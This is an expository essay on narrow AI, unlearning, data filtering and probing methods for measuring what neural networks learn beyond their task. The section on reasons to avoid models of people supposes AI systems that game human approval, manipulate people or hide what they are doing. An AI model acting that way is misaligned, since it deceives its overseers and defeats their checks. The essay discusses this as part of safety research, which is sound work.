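In the factory without sound, any English the network had was left over from earlier training, and the network could lose it without getting worse at predicting belt speeds. Other abilities may be harder to separate from the task. If nobody can build a strong network for one task without giving it several other abilities, those abilities occur together because of the task itself or the way networks learn, not just because of the mixture of data that engineers happened to use.

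*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied two obstacles to building specialised networks. Skills may form a hierarchy, in which a skill is very hard to learn until the network has learned its component skills. Skills may also be nonlocal, meaning each is spread over many neurons that other skills use too.

### Learning the components first

Their artificial task extends XOR. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so XOR is the parity of two bits. Each input has four control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit stands for its own fixed group of four task bits, which the network has to discover. When one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its group. When all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

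The compound question is hard to learn by itself because partial progress doesn't help. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still has a 50% chance of answering correctly, since the last bit can reverse the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with 635,376 to choose four.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on an equal mixture of the four simple questions and the compound one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 learned the compound question, most of them within 200 million. When the training data contained only the compound question, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. A shortage of examples can't explain this failure, because these networks saw five times as many examples of the compound question as those trained on the mixture.

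The first layer probably computes the four small parities and the second layer combines them, so the network never has to find 16 bits at once. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and fewer succeeded (19 of 40, or 16 of 40 with a wider layer that roughly matched the number of parameters). But they still learned faster from the mixture than from compound questions alone, so reusing results from an earlier layer can't fully explain the mixture's benefit.

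This obstacle applies only to learning a skill. A finished network could compute the 16-bit parity while ignoring the control bits, and would then be unable to answer the simple questions. Training on the components may therefore be necessary even if the finished network doesn't need those separate abilities.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text.

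### Skills that share neurons

If broad training is necessary, engineers could still train a general network and then remove the skills they don't want. Removing a skill would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

To test this, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of questions, each with three simple parities and a compound of the three. They then pruned the networks to keep only the first family's compound skill, starting with the neurons whose removal least changed the error on that skill. Some neurons mattered for questions in both families.

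Pruning quickly damaged the wanted skill, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That is too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But even after the researchers had removed as many neurons as the wanted skill could do without, a little training often brought back some of the unwanted compound skill. The result depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning separated the two skills cleanly.

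Superposition is one possible reason for the sharing. Another is that the loss gives a network no incentive to keep skills in separate neurons. Michaud and colleagues added such an incentive by training further on the wanted skill with a penalty called the group lasso,

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²),

where g is a neuron and the θᵢ are its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights. The square root gives the length of the neuron's list of weights. Reducing that length from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 1.1 to 1, so weak neurons shrink all the way to zero. A penalty on the squared length would fall by only 0.01 in the first case and by 0.21 in the second.

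After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the researchers could prune more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The entanglement was therefore a result of ordinary training and wasn't necessary for the wanted skill.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

Michaud and colleagues then compared ways of making a small specialist network for two more natural tasks. One was recognising only the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started with a general network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised digits with 98.7% accuracy. The specialist had to reach 97% accuracy on even digits.

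They pruned the general network in two ways, with and without the group lasso. They also trained small networks from scratch and by distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". For a given number of neurons, both kinds of pruning reached 97% with less data than the other methods. Only pruning consistently produced a good enough specialist with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

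The second task was to predict the next token in Python programs. The researchers removed between 50% and 95% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and between 50% and 90% of the dimensions that carry information from layer to layer. They then trained the remaining network on Python. For a given size and amount of Python data, this worked substantially better than training from scratch or distilling a model with 8 billion parameters.

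The comparison is useful to anyone who already has a general model, but it provides little evidence about whether a Python specialist needs general training. The pruned networks kept weights from Llama's original training, while the students started from random weights, and the comparison doesn't count the data used in that original training. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining the student substantially improved distillation.

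More importantly, the researchers tested the digit and Python specialists only on the task each was meant to keep, so we don't know whether the pruned Llama lost its knowledge of anything else. They acknowledge this, and add that their pruning method was simple and their settings for the language models were probably not the best.

Choosing what to remove at random worked about as well as choosing by estimated importance. In one test, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions between layers. The model pruned by estimated importance took 5,365 training steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301 at the same step. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of "Python neurons". The evidence is better for neurons than for dimensions, because the importance estimates had a correlation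 of 0.80 with the measured effects of removing neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions. The choice of dimensions by importance may therefore have been close to random itself.

### Removing a skill or hiding it

Engineers more often keep the whole network and try to train the unwanted skill out of it, which researchers call unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress it, and says true removal often means changing every parameter. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines true forgetting as behaving like a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and calls achieving it an open challenge for large language models.

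Even that standard may be too weak if it covers only present behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with one model trained on English and Korean and another trained on English alone. The researchers trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

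A student with random starting weights, trained to copy the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. The difference therefore came from something left in the bilingual model's weights that its outputs did not reveal. The researchers also applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a new network. The new network kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher. At least in a model of this size (100 million parameters), the network learned both languages because the data contained both, not because either depended on the other.

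Samanta and colleagues partly recovered a silenced feature in a small network by restoring one bias. The same network also shows why training might hide a feature instead of removing it. They placed features A and B in opposite directions along one axis of the hidden layer. Deleting B's direction also deleted A's, which raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output weights and biases to silence B left A's error unchanged.

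When the weights that form the hidden representation were also trainable, training only the other outputs could weaken B, even though B's output didn't affect the loss. A skill can therefore fade because other tasks interfere with it. This may be part of why language skills fade in robot controllers, although this experiment is too simple to establish that.

Tests for hidden skills can also mislead. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers. For one test, they retrained a classifier without pictures of birds, starting from weights pretrained on another dataset. The retrained classifier recognised no birds. They then pushed its activations towards features associated with birds, found in the original classifier, and its accuracy on birds rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Most of the other methods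 gave similar results, but accuracy stayed at 0% with a method that resets layers.

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress information, but their test may supply the missing information itself, because it copies feature values from the original classifier and multiplies the difference by ten. A high score shows that the later layers can still turn those features into the answer "bird". It is weaker evidence that the retrained classifier still computes the features. A score of zero could mean only that the later layers can no longer use them.

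*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that avoids part of this problem. The researchers measured how a language model's activations changed when they made it unlearn one set of facts. They then used that change to steer a model that had unlearned a different set, and recovered some of the facts in that second set. Since the steering did not contain those facts, they must still have been in the model in some form.

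### Leaving a skill out of the data

A cleaner way to test whether skills can be separated is to never teach the network the unwanted one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models that know biology but not medicine. They used a classifier to find medical tokens in the training text, then either hid those tokens from the model or excluded them from the loss.

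After training with medical tokens hidden, the largest model predicted medical articles only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training on unfiltered text with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering became more effective as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

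This is strong evidence that a model can learn one subject without a closely related one. It doesn't contradict the parity experiment, because biology may contain the components of medicine without depending on medicine. Engineers may find it easier to leave out an advanced skill than the simpler skills that a wanted skill depends on.

### Reasons to avoid models of people

Some researchers want this kind of separation for safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant recommended more work on advanced AI systems that don't model people's preferences or thinking.

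Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that checking an AI system's work is more informative when the system has no model of people. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and people check the plan. Without such a model, a plan that looks good to them is fairly good evidence of a sound design. But if the system can predict what people approve of, the plan may look good for that reason instead. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student's high exam score, which is less informative if the student studied past exams instead of the subject.

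Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that knowledge of people makes mistakes more dangerous. A programming error that reversed a system's goal would do more harm in a system that pursues human preferences than in one that solves puzzles. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system manipulate people or hide what it was doing. They don't consider these arguments decisive. They accept that it is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on human preferences, and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

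A related proposal, STEM AI, is to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internals to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a system might do valuable work on problems like protein folding without learning enough about people to deceive them. It would be of little use for work that requires understanding people.

### Traces of the authors

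Both ideas assume that restricted data produces a restricted network. This must be true in extreme cases, such as the factory readings that are the same whether the workers speak English or Finnish. But technical data usually contains some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves point out that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers.

A model can learn some of a skill from small traces of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an earlier language model, could produce basic French because some of its English training documents contained short French passages. They also found that labelling errors made their own filtering less effective.

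How much a network gains from modelling the people who wrote its training data depends on its task. Suppose it has to solve physics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the authors choose a multiple of ten half the time. Learning this habit lowers the loss by about 0.7 bits per answer for a network that can't solve the problems, but doesn't help one that can, because the problem already determines the answer. If the task also includes predicting the text of the problems, knowing the authors' habits helps even a network that can solve every problem, since the laws of physics don't determine which question comes next.

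The training method matters too. If people grade the system's reasoning as well as its answers, their grades contain information about human judgement, even when the subject is physics. A network that learned nothing about people in training could still learn about them from what it encounters in use.

These objections show that technical data can teach a network something about people, but learning that authors like round numbers is much less than learning a psychological model that would help to manipulate them. The medical experiment suggests that careful filtering can keep a network's knowledge of a subject very poor. Knowledge of people would be harder to filter out, because medical terms are relatively easy to label, while a physics textbook contains evidence of its authors' habits in its choice of examples, its order and its tidy answers.

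## How excess structure is measured

Suppose engineers have trained a language model on physics textbooks and want to know whether it has learned more about the people who wrote them than its task requires. A single probe can't tell them. They need several measurements, and it helps to make them in this order:

1. State the task, the inputs, the loss and the level of performance, and work out what that level requires.
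2. Show that a simple probe can read the variable from the activations.
3. Show that the variable is easier to read than in the raw input and in the untrained network.
4. Remove or change the variable and check whether the output changes.
5. Check whether performance survives without the variable.

For four bits we can calculate the requirement exactly, but nobody can do that for ordinary text. Researchers then have to rely on the last check. (Extracting probabilities from an agent's choices and the inductive-bias probe both test behaviour, so neither locates a variable inside the network.)

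### Is the probe reading or memorising?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with ELMo, an early language model. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define

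selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorising. It also tends to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detects the plural ending and the name separately and combines them itself.

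The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. I would be more careful, because selectivity also rises when the control task gets harder.

ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity than its first (31.4 against 26.0), although the probe tags parts of speech slightly less accurately there (96.6% against 97.2%). Selectivity is higher only because accuracy on the control task falls by 6 points. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, but that doesn't mean the layer contains more grammar.

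Low selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies words clearly makes any labels attached to words easier to learn, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

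A good control preserves any shortcut that a probe could use on the real task. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

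### How much effort the reading takes

Two probes can reach the same accuracy but need very different amounts of training or complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort as the number of bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In their "online" code, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

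L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations),

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe after i blocks.

Suppose we send 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If a probe gives each correct label a probability of 90% after 100 examples, the other 900 labels take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If a second probe gives 60% after 100 examples and 90% after 500, the total is 471 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the first needed far fewer examples.

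Another version, the "variational" code, includes the cost of the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)].

Both sides agree in advance on a distribution α over the probe's weights, and β is the distribution after training. The average is over weights drawn from β. The first term is large when the probe needs many precisely set weights.

Voita and Titov repeated the test with random tags. On ELMo's input word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send with the online code, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

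They also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, to see what training had added. These figures are for parts of speech in a larger dataset.

| Activations | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 91.3 | 462 |
| First layer with random weights | 95.7 | 294 |
| First layer after training | 97.8 | 192 |

The trained layer saves 270,000 bits compared with the word vectors, but the layer with random weights saves 168,000, presumably by mixing in information from neighbouring words. Training the layer therefore made parts of speech easier to read, but it accounts for only 102,000 bits, less than half of the improvement. The word vectors also came from the trained model, so this comparison leaves out the effect of training on them.

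The two codes can also give opposite results. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code used more bits for ELMo's second trained layer than for the random one (56,800 against 54,300), but the online code used fewer (55,000 against 65,000).

### Information that a particular reader can use

In Shannon's theory, processing can't add information, so no layer of a network can contain more information about a variable than the input does. Ordinary mutual information therefore can't show what a network has built. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing.

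They therefore limit the reader to a family V of prediction functions and define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any f in V achieves,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to X. If V contains every function, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

The XOR example shows how usable information differs from ordinary information. Two fair bits contain 1 bit of ordinary information about whether they differ, but a linear classifier can use none of it. Once a layer has computed whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, a linear classifier can read the answer, so usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. If the layer didn't produce the same increase before training, the increase came from training.

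*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much one variable provides beyond what another already provides. When the second variable is the raw input, this measures in bits what Li and colleagues' "learned" condition treats as yes or no.

The result depends on which readers V includes. A reader with one hidden layer can compute XOR from the raw bits, so for that reader the network has added nothing. A flexible reader also needs more data for a reliable estimate. Linear readers can be misleading too. Li and colleagues point out that, with enough dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

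### Removing a variable and testing again

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's internal representations, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than guessing. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

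The experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to test whether any deletion would do as much harm. The other restored the correct labels and retrained the output layer, to test whether the missing property explained the damage.

| Property | Read by probe (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
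| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any information was removed. The probe identified the starts of phrases well (guessing gives 59.3%), but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the property.

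However, BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries in the task it was trained for.

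The result for grammatical relations has a different problem, which is that the removal also damaged other information. It took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, leaving little information of any kind. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. The table gives the loss in word accuracy, in percentage points, from removing grammatical relations.

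| Method | Projections | Loss from targeted removal | Loss from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 779 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 14.6 | 0.1 |
| LEACE | 41 | 7.3 | 0.4 |

With the original method, random removal did even more harm than removing grammatical relations, so the huge loss from removing them is not evidence that BERT uses them. The newer methods do provide that evidence, but their estimates of the effect differ by a factor of two. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it uses them.

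*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method makes the smallest change that achieves this:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers, so information about a property can survive its removal in non-linear form. For example, the average of two fair bits is (½, ½) whether they match or differ, so LEACE would leave them unchanged if we used it to remove their XOR. The next layer could still compute the XOR, and an experimenter who saw no drop in performance might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removes non-linear information too, and the property becomes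 harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. But keeping fewer dimensions also risks deleting other information.

**Backup pathways.** Later layers can also restore information that an experimenter removed from an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probe accuracy in later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Removing them from the upper layers caused drops of 17 to 46 points. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the property at every layer in turn.

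After removing a variable, researchers should probe the later layers again. They should measure changes in the output probabilities as well as in accuracy, since a variable can affect a network's confidence without changing its answers.

### Which route carries the variable?

Vakalis splits the question of what a network represents into three parts. *Reachability* is whether a training signal contains enough information to identify a variable. *Admission* is whether a simple probe can recover the variable from the trained network above a threshold fixed in advance. *Assignment* is which of several possible routes carries the variable. One coefficient, which accounted for only about 0.3% of the prediction loss, was reachable but not admitted.

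To study assignment, Vakalis built an environment with a parameter that stays constant during each episode. A network could read the parameter directly from individual frames or infer it from how the system responded over time to known inputs, and each method was enough by itself.

Vakalis measured how much the training loss would rise without each route's information, then chose two settings in which the routes ranked in opposite orders. Before training, Vakalis registered the prediction that the network would use whichever route's removal would raise the loss more. To find which route the network used, Vakalis swapped one stream of information at a time between episodes and checked how this affected the probe's reading.

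The frames carried the parameter in every run of both settings. The other route could also carry it, since a probe recovered the parameter with an R² of 0.90 when Vakalis trained networks without the frame route.

The performance lost by removing a route measures how much its information helps a learner that uses it. It doesn't measure which route the network learns first, or how learning one route affects the other. A network that already gets the parameter from the frames may improve little by learning a second route. Vakalis considers several explanations of this kind but doesn't establish which is right.

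In a related test with a recurrent network, probes couldn't read the parameter through the slower route (R² of about −0.03), but that route still improved predictions by about 0.02 bits per token. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

Chance also affects whether a network crosses the probe threshold. Vakalis trained 20 networks with the same design, data and training length, close to the point where the slower route first becomes readable. Nine of them crossed the threshold. A result from one trained network may therefore be weak evidence of what its task or architecture usually produces.

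### A worked example

Suppose a network detects broken bones in X-rays. Half the images come from each of two hospitals, and we want to know whether the network has learned to tell the hospitals apart.

We first have to check whether the task requires the network to represent which hospital a case came from. It doesn't if fractures are equally common and look the same at both hospitals, which we assume here. If one hospital saw more fractures, the hospital would help predict them, and a network that didn't use this information couldn't reach the lowest possible loss.

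| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 90% |
| Same kind of probe on the raw image | 85% |
| Same kind of probe on the untrained network | 84% |
| Control task, with a random label for each patient | 70% |
| Task accuracy lost when we remove the hospital | 0.2 points |

The attribute is readable, because the probe beats the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The probe can memorise some patients, but selectivity is 20 points, so memorisation alone is unlikely to explain the result.

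Most of the information was already in the raw image, which accounts for 35 of the 40 points above guessing. The untrained network preserves nearly all of that.

Training added only 5 or 6 percentage points to the accuracy with which a probe could read the attribute. The gain looks larger in bits. If each probe's confidence matches its accuracy, usable information rises from 0.39 bits in the image to 0.53 bits in the trained network, so about a quarter of the final amount is new. A report should give the gain in both accuracy and bits.

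The attribute is also **hardly used**. The 0.2-point drop in accuracy amounts to 20 more errors in 10,000 images, and removing random directions might cause as many. Before accepting this conclusion, we would check that later layers hadn't recovered the information about the hospital and that the output probabilities had barely changed.

Different results would suggest that training had built surplus structure. Suppose the probe still scored 90% on the trained network but only 55% on the raw image, 56% on the untrained network and 58% on the control task. Training would then have made information about the hospital far more accessible to the probe. If removing that information still lowered task performance by only 0.2 points, and later layers didn't restore it, the network would have learned information that its task doesn't need. Whether the network used it at all would depend on whether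 removing it changed the output more than random removal did.

If removing the hospital information lowered accuracy by 12 points instead, the network would be using it, but the task might still not need it. To test this, we could train a new network with that information blocked. If the new network matched the original's accuracy, the task wouldn't need the information. If it did worse, we would learn less, because training might have failed to find another solution.

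### Why there is no total

In the four-bit example, we could measure everything the network contains beyond its task by subtracting the required entropy from the layer's entropy. But an ordinary network gives almost every input slightly different activations, so the same subtraction would count nearly all the unneeded detail in the input as excess.

Adding up the bits in each readable variable doesn't measure excess structure either, because it can count the same information more than once. For example, a probe might read b₁, b₂ and b₁ XOR b₂ from a layer, which contain 1 bit each but only 2 bits together. Epiplexity measures the total structure a learner takes in, but it doesn't separate what a particular task needs from the rest.

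Probes also detect only the variables that researchers think to test. Linear probes seemed to show that the Othello network had no simple board representation until researchers labeled the squares "mine" and "yours".

Unsupervised feature discovery tries to avoid this problem by searching for features without labels. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation pattern x from a few directions in a large dictionary. In a basic version, it minimises

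‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active (never below 0), and λ is the price of using it. People then name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it.

This loss can produce errors. If one feature is active with strength a, the best value of f is a − λ/2. If the feature is weaker than λ/2, the best value is zero, even if a probe could read the feature easily.

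The loss can also lead the autoencoder to merge features. Suppose "animal" and "whale" have perpendicular directions, and a text about whales activates both with strength 1. Representing them separately adds 2λ to the loss, but a single combined direction adds only about 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "whale and animal" direction and leave its "animal" direction inactive for whales. Someone looking at the "animal" direction might conclude that the network doesn't represent whales as animals.

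The number of features isn't a reliable measure of a network's structure, because the investigator chooses the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can split a single "animal" feature into features for many species, even though the network hasn't changed.

An autoencoder can find features that training did not build. If an untrained layer only rotates its input, all lengths and angles stay the same, so the autoencoder can find the input's own features there. Features found this way therefore need the same comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network as labelled variables do.

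These errors follow from the loss, but we can't work out from the arithmetic how common they are in large models. Measuring this is hard because nobody has a true list of a large model's features to compare with the dictionary. Researchers can make the comparison in toy networks whose features they chose themselves. In a large model, even the part of x that the autoencoder fails to rebuild may contain structure that nobody has named.
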